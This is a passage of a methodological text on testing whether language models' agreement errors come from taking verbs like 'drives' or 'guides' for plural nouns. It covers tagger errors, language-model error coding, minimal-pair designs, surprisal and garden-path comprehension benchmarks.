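Two people can label 400 sentences by hand, but the 2016 test set has 1.21 million, so a researcher would use an automatic part-of-speech tagger. Taggers have long been poor at telling nouns from verbs. Elkahky, Webster and colleagues collected over 30,000 naturally occurring examples where the choice was not trivial in *A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity* (2018). Taggers that scored about 97% on the standard newspaper test got only 57% to 75% of these right. An improved version of the best one reached 89%.

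A score of 97% can hide this because most words in a text are easy to label. Manning, in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, puts the accuracy of the time at 97.3% of words, but only 56% of sentences had every word right. Some labels are also much less reliable than others. UCREL, the Lancaster research centre that tagged the British National Corpus, reports the highest error rate for the label given to finite base forms of ordinary verbs, such as "drive" in "the players drive". Of the words with that label, 15% should have a different one.

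Suppose a researcher uses such a tagger to test whether ambiguous verbs cause agreement errors. If the tagger labels "drives" as a plural noun, the ship sentence is counted as having a plural attractor and no ambiguous verb. The model's error then looks like ordinary attraction, and the researcher misses the cases most relevant to the noun-verb explanation.

Suppose that, in the invented example, the tagger fails on the same sentences as the model, and so misses 12 of the 24 ambiguous verbs among the errors but only one of the 8 among the correct cases. The odds ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.8, and with samples of this size we can no longer rule out chance. If the tagger instead missed half of the ambiguous verbs in both groups, the ratio would hardly change, at 3.1. A tagger can therefore make many mistakes without distorting the comparison much, as long as they don't fall on the same sentences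 as the model's. If the tagger and the model learned from similar text, there is little reason to assume that their mistakes differ.

*The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* has a version of this problem. It used a parser's part-of-speech label to decide whether GPT-2 had continued a sentence with the noun or the verb reading of an ambiguous word. A linguist checked the results and found that the parser-based classification was wrong more often for the noun-verb ambiguity than for the other ambiguities in the study.

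Taggers have improved since. Krovetz (2026), in *A Test Collection for Part-of-Speech Tagging and Word Sense Disambiguation*, tested them on words such as "train", "novel" and "lean", whose meaning changes with their part of speech. Two older taggers, Stanford and TnT, labelled 68% correctly, while a recent transformer-based tagger from the spaCy library reached 92%. The older taggers mainly confused nouns with verbs, and spaCy's errors more often involved nouns and adjectives. Large language models also do well. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), their best results on letters in Late Modern English were around 97%, compared with 94% for CLAWS, an older tagger that combines rules and statistics. But the score fell to about 87% when every label counted equally, however rare, and the test did not measure noun-verb cases separately.

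Wahde, Suvanto and Della Vedova, in *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers*, kept only sentences in which at least one of four standard taggers mislabelled the word being tested, so scores on their set do not measure how often taggers fail in ordinary text. The set does show that taggers can fail on sentences a person would not find difficult. On a related poster, Suvanto gives the example "She had to duck the bird flying towards her", with "duck" labelled as a noun.

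One way to avoid the circularity is to use a dictionary to find words that can be either a noun or a verb. It lists "drives" as both, whatever sentence the word occurs in, so the mistake under study can't affect which candidates are found. People then only have to decide, for a sample of the candidates, whether the word is a verb in its sentence.

### Software and language models as coders

Two studies that report "noun-verb errors" may mean different things, and a list of examples does not reveal the difference. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues built a tool called Errudite (2019), in which the user defines a group of cases explicitly by writing a query. For the ship sentence, the query might ask for every case in which the word before the predicted verb is itself a verb and can also be a plural noun. The software retrieves all matching cases, including those the model answered correctly, so comparing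 errors with correct answers takes almost no extra work. It can also rewrite the matching sentences by a rule and rerun the model on them. Anyone with the query and the data can repeat the count exactly.

A rule that anyone can repeat may still pick out the wrong cases. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a system that generates test questions for language lessons and sorts the faulty ones by keywords in a grader's comments. For example, a question gets the phonetics label if the comment contains "vowel" or "rhyme". When another language model relabelled 450 faulty questions from the same comments and definitions, its agreement with the keyword labels had a kappa of 0.27 for the main label, and the two sets of labels were identical for only 14% of the questions.

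More recent tools let a language model choose the categories. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) gave a model the question, the wrong answer and, where available, the reference answer and correct answers from other models. They asked it to list what a correct solution required, find the first major mistake and give it a short label. The model then grouped the labels into categories and assigned each failure to one. This produced 17 categories, such as computation errors and missing required elements, from a sample of about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets.

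This approach fits agreement errors poorly. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out many classification tasks because the answers contain no reasoning to analyse, and an agreement error, which is a single wrong verb form, contains none either. A language model asked why another model wrote "have" could only guess from the sentence, as a human reader does. Their method also categorises only failures, so it can show which categories are common among the errors but cannot provide the comparison with correct cases that the odds ratio requires.

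The categories of error seem more stable than the share of errors in each. *GRACE* (2026), which studies errors in step-by-step reasoning, derived eight categories from one model's comments on the errors. Comments from a model of another family fell into the same categories, but in different proportions. A figure such as "30% of the errors" may therefore depend on which model analyzed them.

Having the same coder classify the errors again is a weak check. LeGris and colleagues built 148 errors of known category and had a language model classify each one five times. Its labels were about 95% consistent from run to run but only 85% correct, so it repeated many of its mistakes. It labeled 22% of real human errors unclassifiable. Comparing a model's labels with people's is more informative. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, two experts agreed with each other at a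 kappa of 0.76, but a language model's agreement with each of them was only "fair" (between 0.21 and 0.40).

The grader's instructions may be part of the problem. A second group of native speakers in Beesetty's study agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.66, so people could apply the category. The original grader had worked from a broader definition than the people had. When Beesetty gave the same model the exact instructions written for people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. The improvement is large, but it comes from one study by one author, with a single reader per language in each group, and the study leaves out the cases that the second group or the grader found unclear.

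A language model could reasonably code whether a sentence contains an ambiguous verb, using the same written definition as the human coders and checked against their coding on a shared sample. Ambiguous verbs are rare, which is a reason to make that sample large. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that models came closest to human coders on frequent kinds of translation error and did worst on rare ones. If perhaps one sentence in 25 has an ambiguous verb, a random sample of a few hundred sentences would contain too few such verbs to show whether the model could recognise them.

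## Testing the noun-verb explanation with controlled sentences

Even if ambiguous verbs are more common among a model's errors, the sentences that contain them differ from other sentences in many ways. An experimenter can remove most of these differences by writing minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property being tested. "The ship that the player drives" and "The ship that the player chooses" are close to a minimal pair, because only "drives" is also a plural noun. But the two verbs also differ in meaning, length and frequency, so a convincing test needs more than one pair. A brief literature search found no published experiment that compares ambiguous with unambiguous verbs in this position, so the values in the worked example are invented.

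### Measuring the pull towards the plural

Counting errors is a poor measure for a model that makes very few. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, reports that even BERT, an early transformer that fills in a missing word, performed almost perfectly on the 2016 task, and that extra attractors made no noticeable difference. A model can get every sentence right and still come closer to an error in some than in others. Plural preference captures this:

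D = log P(have) − log P(has)

The model computes both probabilities after the same words. D uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. If D is 0, "have" and "has" are equally probable, and if D is positive, "have" is more probable. When D is −1.6, "has" is about five times as probable as "have", and when D is −0.4, it is only about one and a half times as probable. The model's answer counts as correct in both cases.

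A single value of D is weak evidence, because a model may favour the singular or the plural in every sentence. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that GPT-2 agreed more easily with plural subjects than with singular ones in every structure it tested. Subtracting the D of one sentence from the D of a matched one removes any such constant preference.

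The two verb forms must not themselves be ambiguous between noun and verb. The phrase "any questions or need" was a problem for Gulordava and colleagues because "needs" would have been grammatical there as a noun. "Has" cannot be a noun, and "have" is one only in rare phrases such as "the haves and have-nots".

### Two verbs in two tenses

The design uses four versions of a sentence that begins "The ship that the player ___", each with a different verb form. Only "guides" is also a plural noun.

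| | Present | Past | Present minus past |
|---|---|---|---|
| guide | guides: −0.4 | guided: −1.6 | 1.2 |
| own | owns: −1.3 | owned: −1.7 | 0.4 |

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two differences, which statisticians call the interaction:

(−0.4 + 1.6) − (−1.3 + 1.7) = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 nats

Beyond any effect of the present tense, the ambiguous form adds 0.8 nats to the log-odds of "have" over "has", which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The remaining 0.4 nats also appear with "owns", which is not a noun, so they are an effect of present-tense -s in general.

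The past tense controls for the verb's meaning. "Collects" suggests several objects, which might favour a plural, but "collected" suggests them too. In people, the meaning of a nearby word may not affect the choice of verb number much anyway. *Some attractions of verb agreement* reports that plural verbs became more common only after grammatically plural words, whatever number their meaning suggested.

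In this example the model gives "has" a higher probability than "have" in all four sentences, so a count of errors would show no effect. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Considering only the two verb forms, "have" gets 40% of the probability after "guides", 17% after "guided", 21% after "owns" and 15% after "owned", which makes the interaction 17 percentage points. If the model favored the singular much more strongly, with every D 4 nats lower, the interaction would still be 0.8 nats but less than one percentage point. An experimenter who chooses the scale after seeing the results can therefore make many interactions look large or small.

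### Choosing the words

"Drives", the verb that started the discussion, is a bad choice for this design because its past tense, "drove", is also a singular noun, as in "a drove of cattle". If the model treated "drove" as a noun, D would be lower in the past tense, and the difference between "drives" and "drove" would exaggerate the effect of "drives". "Steers" would otherwise be a natural control for "guides", but it is also a plural noun for cattle, so it could also raise D and hide a real effect.

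A dictionary is a more reliable way to find such cases than intuition. In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) used the lexical database WordNet to exclude every word listed as both a noun and a verb. They also dropped very common and very rare words, kept only words of three to eight letters, and separated verbs that take an object from verbs that do not. They were writing test sentences for BERT and for people, but the same WordNet filter would suit the control verbs here. It would exclude some verbs whose noun use hardly anyone knows, but English has plenty of others.

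The ambiguous verbs need a stricter check, because a dictionary shows that the noun exists but not how common it is. The subject also matters, because it can form a familiar compound with the verb. "Player guides" is an ordinary compound for books that help people play a game, whereas "lander lands" is hard to understand as a compound. If every ambiguous verb forms a familiar compound with its subject, the experiment cannot show what effect an ambiguous verb has when there is no such compound.

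### What the rival explanations predict

The interaction is useful because other explanations of the error predict different results in the four sentences.

| Explanation | "guides" compared with "guided" | "owns" compared with "owned" |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes the verb for a plural noun | D rises | no change |
| The ending -s favours a plural verb | D rises | D rises equally |
| The model copies the number of the last verb | D falls | D falls equally |

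Models might copy the number of an earlier verb because verbs near each other often have the same number. In the ship sentence, "drives" is singular, so copying its number would give the correct "has" and could hide a misreading. If copying lowered D by 1 nat after both present-tense verbs, D would hardly differ between "guides" and "guided", but the interaction would still be 0.8.

The effect of the ending can also be tested without verbs, using singular nouns that end in -s. If the letters alone favour a plural, "The key to the atlas" should raise D compared with "The key to the map". *The quick brown fox run over one lazy geese* (Alcock, 2009) reports a similar test with speech. British participants heard sentences containing singular nouns that sound like plurals, such as "fox" and "cheese", and repeated the last word as quickly as they could. When that word was a verb, they were faster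 if it agreed with the noun's singular number, so the plural sound did not reverse the agreement. When it was the noun itself, after "one" or "three", the plural sound removed the usual advantage of the grammatical version. A language model may differ from people, especially if it processes -s as a separate token.

Length and rarity need a different test. A long or rare verb might reduce the subject's influence on the model's prediction, moving D towards the value it would have without a subject. After the singular "ship", this could raise D, just as a plural noun would. The experimenter can check by making only the first noun plural, as in "The ships that the player guides". D should now fall if a difficult verb weakens the subject's influence, because the plural subject favours "have", but rise as before if the model treats "guides" as a plural noun.

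An unambiguous control verb with the same total frequency as "guides" will be more frequent as a verb, because the total for "guides" includes its uses as a noun. An experimenter could use two sets of controls, one matched on total frequency and one on frequency as a verb.

### An attractor or a compound subject

A verb misread as a noun could lead to "have" in two ways, and an interaction of 0.8 nats would fit both. In the attractor version, "drives" interferes with agreement while "ship" remains the subject. In the compound version, the model reads "the player drives" as the subject of the relative clause, and "have" correctly agrees with it. The tests below are proposals for distinguishing the two versions, not published experiments.

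The compound version makes the interaction harder to interpret as an error, because "The ship that the player guides" allows both structures and a good model should keep some probability for each. Suppose that if "guides" is a verb, "has" follows with a probability of 1% and "have" with 0.2%, so that D is −1.6, as it is after "guided". Suppose also that if "player guides" is a compound, "have" follows with a probability of 4% and "has" almost never. A model that gave the compound a probability of only 6% would then have a D of −0.8, which is 0.8 nats higher than after "guided", without having misread anything.

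"The player guides" can be read as a noun phrase, with "player guides" as a compound. Replacing "the player" with "he" rules out this reading, as does adding an adverb ("the player often guides"). *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* found that adverbs between a subject and its verb had little effect on agreement in GPT-2, so adding "often" should have little other effect on the model. All four verb forms still need to appear with "he" and with "often", so that any general effect of these words cancels out.

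If the interaction disappears in both tests, the compound version becomes more likely. If it remains, the model is responding to the form "guides" even where the grammar allows only a verb. Turk and Neu describe a theory of human memory that could explain such a response. In this theory, a verb triggers a search for a noun with matching features, and people store an ambiguous noun with all the features its form could have. The theory is about nouns, but one could extend it to "guides", which would then keep the features of a plural noun even when it is a verb.

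Any interaction that remains could also come from pairs of adjacent words, because "guides have" is common in text. Adding words after "guides", as in "The ship that he guides every day", separates it from "have". The result would be informative mainly if the effect persisted, because the added distance may also weaken a real attractor. *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (2023) found that a nearby attractor with the same number as the verb led a language model to accept ungrammatical sentences, while people were mostly not misled.

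Another test looks at which word the model expects after "The ship that the player guides have damaged". In the compound version, "ship" still lacks a verb, so a likely next word is "is". In the attractor version, "have damaged" is already the verb of "ship" and needs an object, so "the" or "a" should follow. Comparing the probability of a verb with that of an article shows which structure the model favours at that point. But the experimenter supplied "have", and only the compound reading makes it grammatical after "guides". The model may therefore switch to the compound when it reads "have", even if it did not expect "have" for that reason. The test is more convincing if the model expects an object even though the compound would make the sentence grammatical, because that result counts against the compound version.

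| Test | Compound version | Attractor version, if the form alone matters |
|---|---|---|
| "he guides" | no interaction | interaction remains |
| "the player often guides" | no interaction | interaction remains |
| after "have damaged" | another verb | an object |

The attractor version could also hold only where the surrounding words allow a noun. Then "he" and "often" would remove the interaction too, and only the continuation after "have" would help to separate the versions. This variant is grammatically odd, because the relative clause has no verb if "drives" is a noun and "ship" is the subject of "have". But a network need not give a sentence one consistent structure, so the oddness is not a reason to dismiss the variant.

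### Further predictions

If the model mistakes some verbs for nouns, it should do so more often with forms that are usually nouns. Across many verbs, the rise in D from the past to the present tense should be larger for those whose present-tense form is more often a noun in ordinary text. If the -s ending alone caused the rise, the rise would be about the same for all the verbs. The best way to measure how often each form is a noun is to use the model's training text, with people checking a sample by hand. A positive result would still not rule out an effect of adjacent words, because a form that is often a plural noun is also often followed by "have".

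The reversed effect predicted for "The ships that the players guide" gives a stricter test. D should be lower after "guide" than after "guided", but should not differ between "own" and "owned". The ending -s cannot cause this result because "guide" lacks it, and copying the number of the last verb would raise D. Few other explanations predict a shift towards the singular here, so such a shift would be strong evidence for the noun-verb explanation.

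Failing to find the reversed effect would be weaker evidence, because singular attractors affect some models much less than plural ones. In the experiment by von der Malsburg and Padó, a singular noun after a plural subject lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by about 0.4 bits, compared with 2.4 bits for a plural noun after a singular subject. If "guide" and "guides" work like real nouns, the reversed effect could be a sixth as large as the original, and an experiment big enough to detect the original might miss the reversed effect.

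Another reason to expect a small effect for the compound version is that English speakers avoid regular plurals as the first part of a compound. Alcock cites a study by Haskell and colleagues in which people disliked "rats eater". So "the players guide", without an apostrophe, is a less likely noun phrase than "the player guides". A clear reversal with bare forms would favour the attractor version somewhat.

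### Sentences, verbs and tokens

A model computes the same probabilities every time it reads the same text, so repeating a sentence adds no information. The uncertainty comes from the choice of sentences, verbs and models. For a claim about ambiguous verbs in general, the number of different verbs matters most. Suppose an experimenter puts "guide" and "own" into 100 different beginnings, with a new pair of nouns each time. The resulting 400 values of D would give a precise estimate of the interaction for these two verbs but almost no evidence about other ambiguous verbs, because any peculiarity of "guides" would affect all 100 beginnings.

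The results should therefore include a separate interaction for each pair of verbs. An average of 0.8 nats over eight pairs could mean that every pair has an interaction near 0.8, or that one pair has an interaction of 5 and the other seven have 0.2 each. In the second case the standard error is 0.6, so the average would not differ reliably from zero, and the experimenter would have found only one unusual verb. Reporting the interaction for each sentence beginning as well would show whether a few familiar compounds, such as "player guides", produce the whole effect.

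Mixed-effects regression handles both kinds of variation together by estimating the average effect of each factor while allowing sentences or verbs to differ from that average. Turk and Neu allowed the size of the attraction effect to vary from one set of sentences to another. For the ship design, the regression should also let the effect of tense vary from verb to verb. If it lets verbs differ only in their average D, it treats 100 sentences with "guides" as 100 independent pieces of evidence about ambiguity.

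Von der Malsburg and Padó treated their eleven models like participants in an experiment, so their analysis also covered differences between models. Their full regressions did not converge reliably, and their analyses of single sentence types allowed models and sentences to differ only in average surprisal. A larger experiment may need a similar compromise, which is another reason to report the result for each verb.

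Testing several models is especially important with relative clauses. Von der Malsburg and Padó also tested 384 sentences like "The marines who the officer want to promote", in which the verb belongs to the relative clause. The models disagreed widely, and none reproduced the pattern of human reading times. For example, the three XGLM models, trained on many languages, showed no ordinary attraction effect in these sentences. The verb in the ship sentence comes after the relative clause, not inside it, but given these results it would be unwise to assume that all models treat the ship sentence alike.

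Researchers also need to check how each model divides the words into tokens. "Have" and "has" are usually single tokens, so their probabilities can be compared directly. The same comparison can mislead with a less common pair. If a model splits "admires" into "admire" and "s", the probability of the token "admire" includes the cases in which "s" follows, so "admires" can never be more probable than "admire", whatever the subject. The correct probability for the plural form is that of "admire" multiplied by the probability that the word ends there.

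Other splits do not have this flaw but may still make the longer form look less probable. Von der Malsburg and Padó mention recent evidence of such a penalty, but their results were qualitatively the same when they removed all split verbs. Michaelov and Arnett analysed split and unsplit verbs separately, which is safer when many forms are split. They also found that early in training the models' preference for the plural form was much weaker with "stimulate" than with other verbs. Repeating the ship experiment with "is" and "are" would therefore be sensible.

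The verb inside the relative clause can also be split into several tokens. If "guides" is one token while "owns" is "own" plus "s", the two verbs differ in more than whether they can be nouns. The experimenter should compare verbs that the model splits in the same way.

### Nonsense sentences as a control

A model may choose the right verb because it has learned which words usually occur together. Gulordava and colleagues gave the example "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", where knowing that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't would be enough. To remove such clues, they made nine nonsense versions of each original sentence. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The accuracy of a simple model that predicts words from counts of short sequences fell from 63.4% to 43.4% in English, which is below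 chance. Their LSTM's accuracy fell by only 7 points, so it must have relied on more than familiar word sequences.

The experimenter can apply the same method to the ship design by keeping the four verb forms and replacing "ship" and "player" with random singular nouns, as in "The shuttle that the honesty guides". This removes familiar compounds like "player guides". If the interaction remains, the model can shift towards the plural without a familiar compound. The filter that Gulordava and colleagues used against ambiguous words should apply only to the random nouns, because it would otherwise exclude "guides".

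Nonsense itself also affects accuracy, however. Lasri and colleagues compared BERT with 270 people on nonsense sentences such as "The admissions sing". Both did worse than on normal sentences, and BERT's accuracy generally fell more than people's when there was an attractor. An ambiguous verb might therefore have a larger effect in nonsense merely because the rest of the sentence is less helpful. Gulordava and colleagues also noted that neither verb form was ever the most probable next word in their nonsense sentences, so D would compare two continuations that are unlikely under the model. For both reasons, the nonsense version also needs all four verb forms.

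Random replacement can also create new ambiguities. One of the Italian constructions in the 2018 study required a noun to agree with its article, with one or more adjectives between them. The LSTM scored 98.6% on the original sentences and 91.7% on the nonsense ones, while people scored about 98% on both. In a footnote, Gulordava and colleagues attribute the drop to a few adjectives that could be reread as nouns. They may well be right, but this explanation, like the one for "drives", comes from reading the errors. The test had 14 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so the model failed on only about ten nonsense sentences, and a handful of words could account for most of the failures.

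Another of their Italian examples resembles the compound version. It translates as "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", where "pedestrian" should be singular to match "orchard". Both the people and the model preferred the plural, which makes "pedestrian" describe the rules. In Italian the adjective comes last, right after "rules", so the plural is grammatical and is an error only if "pedestrian" is meant to describe the orchard.

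### The nearest published experiments

Duff (2022) proposed a test for people based on the same reasoning. In "the word 'dogs' written on the sidewalk", the subject refers to one word, so the verb should be "is". If readers briefly think of several animals, a plural noun may stay in memory and attract the verb towards "are". Attraction would then show that readers had considered a meaning the sentence rules out. A lack of attraction would be harder to interpret, because readers might consider the plural meaning and then forget it.

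For language models, the closest evidence comes from Turk and Neu's Russian experiment. The genitive singular "večerinki" ("of a party") has the same form as the nominative plural ("parties"). Like "drives", it looks like a possible plural subject but is not one in its sentence. According to Turk and Neu, an earlier study by Slioussar found that people made more agreement errors after such singulars than after genuine genitive plurals. Their Russian model did not reproduce this pattern. A genuine plural lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by only 0.04 compared with the misleading singular. In the accusative, where only the plural looks like a plural subject, the difference was 0.54.

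Turk and Neu suggest that language models may rely less on superficial resemblance and more on context than people do. If so, a model should also be able to tell from context that "drives" is a verb. But a difference near zero could also arise if the genuine plural and the misleading singular both attracted the verb equally. Distinguishing these explanations would require a genitive singular that does not look like a plural, for the same reason that the ship design needs "owns" next to "guides".

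## Finding out which reading the model took

Agreement is an indirect test of whether a model can use context to identify "drives" as a verb, because the choice between "has" and "have" also depends on other things. A researcher can test the model's reading more directly by measuring the probability it assigns to the next words, having it finish the sentence, or asking it a question about the sentence.

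"The complex houses married soldiers" can serve as an example for all three tests. Here "complex" is a noun meaning a group of buildings, and "houses" is a verb. Most people first read "complex houses" as a noun phrase meaning complicated houses, and have to start again when they reach "married soldiers". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its beginning suggests a structure that a later word rules out. "The old man the boat" is another, in which "the old" means old people and "man" is the verb.

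"Rules out" is slightly too strong for both sentences. "Married" can be a past-tense verb, so "complex houses" could grammatically be its subject, and only the meaning excludes that reading. "Man" can also still be a noun when "the" follows it, as in "The old man the boat carried was asleep". A stricter test would use "The complex houses them", because "them" cannot follow "complex houses" if that is a noun phrase.

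### How people read ambiguous words

Psychologists have argued about whether readers choose between noun and verb at once or wait. Frazier and Rayner (1987) used phrases such as "the desert trains", which can mean trains in a desert or can begin a sentence about what the desert trains people to do. They compared these with "this desert trains", where "trains" has to be a verb, and "these desert trains", where it has to be a noun. According to *MacDonald (1993)*, a University of Hamburg page of notes on the debate, people read the ambiguous words faster than the unambiguous ones but were slower at the end of the sentence. This fits the view that readers wait, since they would save effort by leaving the category open and take longer when later words force a choice.

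MacDonald (1993) objected to the comparison phrases. "This" and "these" usually point to something the reader already knows about, but nothing earlier had mentioned a desert. If readers slowed down for that reason, the ambiguous phrase would look fast only by comparison. MacDonald argued that readers do not wait, but immediately use how often a word is a noun or a verb and how plausible each reading is. In a version of her experiment described by Psychology Software Tools, participants see a sentence one word at a time and then answer a simple question about it.

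Later eye-tracking evidence suggests that how often a word is used as a noun or a verb affects reading earlier than story context does. Boland and Blodgett (2001), in *Understanding the Constraints on Syntactic Generation*, had people read short stories containing sentences like "She saw him duck" and "She saw his duck". The pronoun settles whether "duck" is a verb or a noun, but the word's general noun and verb frequencies still affected readers' first fixations on it. The story's topic, someone's pets or someone's actions, had an effect only several words later, when readers were more likely to look back if the sentence did not fit the story.

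So a word's usual category can affect people even where the grammar allows only the other one. Comparing "he guides" with "he guided" tests for a similar effect in models. But a longer fixation on "duck" does not mean the reader thought of a bird, just as a change in a model's probabilities does not mean it took the wrong reading.

### Surprisal after the ambiguous word

A language model must predict the next word at every step, but it can allow for both readings by giving some probability to the continuations of each, where a reader might wait. The surprisal of "married" can show how much probability the model gave to the verb reading. If the model favoured the noun reading, "married" should be more surprising after "The complex houses" than after "The complex housed", since "housed" cannot be a noun.

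Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, describe the probability of the next word as a weighted average over the possible structures. With two readings and q as the probability of the noun reading, this gives

P(married) = q × P(married | noun) + (1 − q) × P(married | verb)

Suppose "married" has a probability of 0.2% if "houses" is a verb, the same as after "housed", and practically zero if "houses" is a noun. If the model gives the noun reading a probability of q, the surprisal of "married" is −log₂(1 − q) bits higher after "houses" than after "housed". The difference is 1 bit if q is 50%, 3.3 bits if it is 90% and 6.6 bits if it is 99%. Conversely, a difference of 2 bits would mean that q is 75%.

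This estimate of q is too low if the word is still possible under the noun reading. If "married" has a probability of 0.01% under that reading and q is 90%, the extra surprisal is 2.8 bits, and working backwards gives about 86%. The error can be much larger. Timkey and colleagues tested this with networks that predict a sentence's structure along with its words, which let them remove every structure containing the correct reading. The word that should then have been impossible was still far less surprising than human reading times would require. A model can therefore assign all its probability to a misreading and show only a modest rise in surprisal.

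A word can also be surprising for reasons unrelated to structure. *The dog chased the table* is odder than *The dog chased the cat*, but the structure is the same. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) gives this example and uses a formula that splits surprisal into how much the word changes the probabilities of the possible structures and how unexpected the word remains after that change. Only the first part bears on whether the model misread "houses". To measure it directly, Zhou and colleagues built a parser that estimates the probabilities of whole sentence structures before and after each word. In "The old man the boat", they expect most of the probability to be on structures with "man" as a noun until the second "the" shifts it.

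Without such a parser, the experimenter has to use control sentences to remove the second part. As in the ship design, they also need an unambiguous pair, such as "contains" and "contained", to subtract any effect of tense.

Much of the research on surprisal in 2026 is instead about whether surprisal explains how hard people find garden-path sentences. It appears to greatly understate the difficulty. Timkey and colleagues cite data in which sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset" took people over 300 milliseconds longer to read than unambiguous versions, while GPT-2's surprisal predicted a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds. One possible reason is that models keep more readings open than people do. When Timkey and colleagues limited their networks to between two and ten structures at a time, the predicted slowdown grew but was still far too small.

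The mismatch may come from how the models were trained. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 further on human reading times for garden-path sentences. On sentences left out of this training, the smallest version then predicted 73% to 83% of the human slowdown at the word after the disambiguating one, compared with 7% to 19% before. Yoshida and colleagues worry that if training can produce almost any pattern of surprisal, no reading data could count against the theory that surprisal determines difficulty.

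Neither side of the dispute tested people on noun-verb sentences. The dispute also does not undermine the comparison of "houses" with "housed", because a researcher can find out which reading a model favoured by comparing the same model's results for the two words, without converting bits into milliseconds.

### Letting the model finish the sentence

The researcher can also sample many continuations of "The complex houses", choosing each next word at random according to the model's probabilities. Some continuations treat "houses" as a noun, such as "were built in the 1920s". Others treat it as a verb, such as "a gym and two restaurants". If 70 of 100 continuations treat "houses" as a noun, the model's probability for that reading is probably between 60% and 78%.

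In 2021, *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* applied this method to GPT-2 and an LSTM. Both could keep several readings open at once, and words that resolved the ambiguity often shifted the continuations towards the correct reading. Timkey and colleagues still describe the number of readings that models keep open as poorly understood, although evidence from models' internal states also points to more than one. A model may therefore not have taken a single reading, for example when 70% of its continuations treat the word as a noun and the rest do not.

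If the software always picks the most probable next word, a model with a 60% preference for the noun will look completely certain. The continuations also have to be long enough to show which reading the model took. "The complex houses in the north" could continue with "are expensive", which makes "houses" a noun, or "wing a small museum", which makes it a verb.

Researchers can check the results of sampling against surprisal. If the noun reading has a probability of 70%, as estimated from sampling, a word that rules it out should be about 1.7 bits more surprising than in the control. A much smaller rise would suggest that the word was still possible under the noun reading, or that the researcher had sorted the continuations wrongly.

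In the ship sentence, sampling also improves on the "have damaged" test because the experimenter no longer has to supply "have". If the model writes "have" on its own, the rest of its sentence shows whether "ship" gets another verb later, as it should if "player drives" was the subject. But this can require many samples. If "have" has a probability of 0.2% after "drives", a thousand continuations will contain only about two examples.

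### Asking a question about the sentence

Someone who understands "The complex houses married soldiers" should answer no to "Are there complex houses?" Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked both people and 31 models this question in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. The question comes from one of 40 noun-verb items, each pairing a garden-path sentence with a control. The control here is "The complex housed married soldiers".

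Each model's prompt contained four worked examples with other kinds of sentence, then the test sentence and the question. The researchers repeated this with eight versions of the prompt and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the right and wrong answers. The human participants saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and had five seconds to answer. Each person got a single sentence, and a missing answer counted as wrong.

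People were right on only 18.5% of the noun-verb garden paths. OpenAI's models did better, with 66% for o3, 63% for GPT-4.1 and 45% for GPT-5. The comparison favours the models because they received the whole sentence together with the question. With only 40 items, the difference between o3 and GPT-4.1 is too small to be meaningful.

GPT-5 and o3 can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and these scores come from their low reasoning setting. At the high setting, GPT-5 rose 36 points to 81%, and o3 rose 12 points to 78%. But all the Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters and all three DeepSeek models did worse on these items with reasoning. A correct answer after long reasoning shows only that the model ended up with the right reading, since it may have started with the wrong one.

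None of these scores says how often a model misread the verb, because a model can answer wrongly for other reasons. The control sentences give an estimate of how often that happens. Suppose that a misreading always leads to "yes", and that a model which reads the verb correctly does as well as on the control. If m is the share of misreadings, then

accuracy on garden paths = (1 − m) × accuracy on controls

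The accuracies below are from the paper's appendix, and the last column applies this formula to them.

| Model | Garden paths | Controls | Implied misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 66% | 89% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 88% | 28% |
| GPT-5, low effort | 45% | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 11B, instruction-tuned | 72% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen 32B | 28% | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen 0.6B | 65% | 64% | none |

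Qwen 0.6B, a very small model, scored almost the same as o3 on the garden paths. But it did no better on the controls, so its score of 65% isn't evidence that it understood the sentences. GPT-5 was wrong on 55% of the garden paths and 20% of the controls, and the ambiguity may explain the 35-point gap. The paper doesn't report how accurate people were on these controls, so we can't tell how much of their 18.5% error rate the ambiguity might explain.

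Another group of sentences in the study shows that the garden-path score can be misleading by itself. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the models had to say whether the man hunted the deer. At low effort, GPT-5 was right on 32% of these sentences and only 27% of the controls, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". The misleading structure was apparently not the problem, although the 32% alone would suggest a severe garden-path effect. The model may simply have inferred that a man hunting near a deer is probably hunting the deer.

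The verb in the ship sentence ends in -s, but only two of the 40 noun-verb items have such a verb ("houses" and "addresses"). The others are like "The hard drive the cattle", where the verb could be a singular noun and the subject is an adjective used for a group of people. That use is rare and may itself cause difficulty, although past-tense controls would share that difficulty. The results are therefore good evidence that these models confuse nouns with verbs, but they provide little evidence about singular verbs that look like plural nouns.

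### Other reasons for a wrong answer

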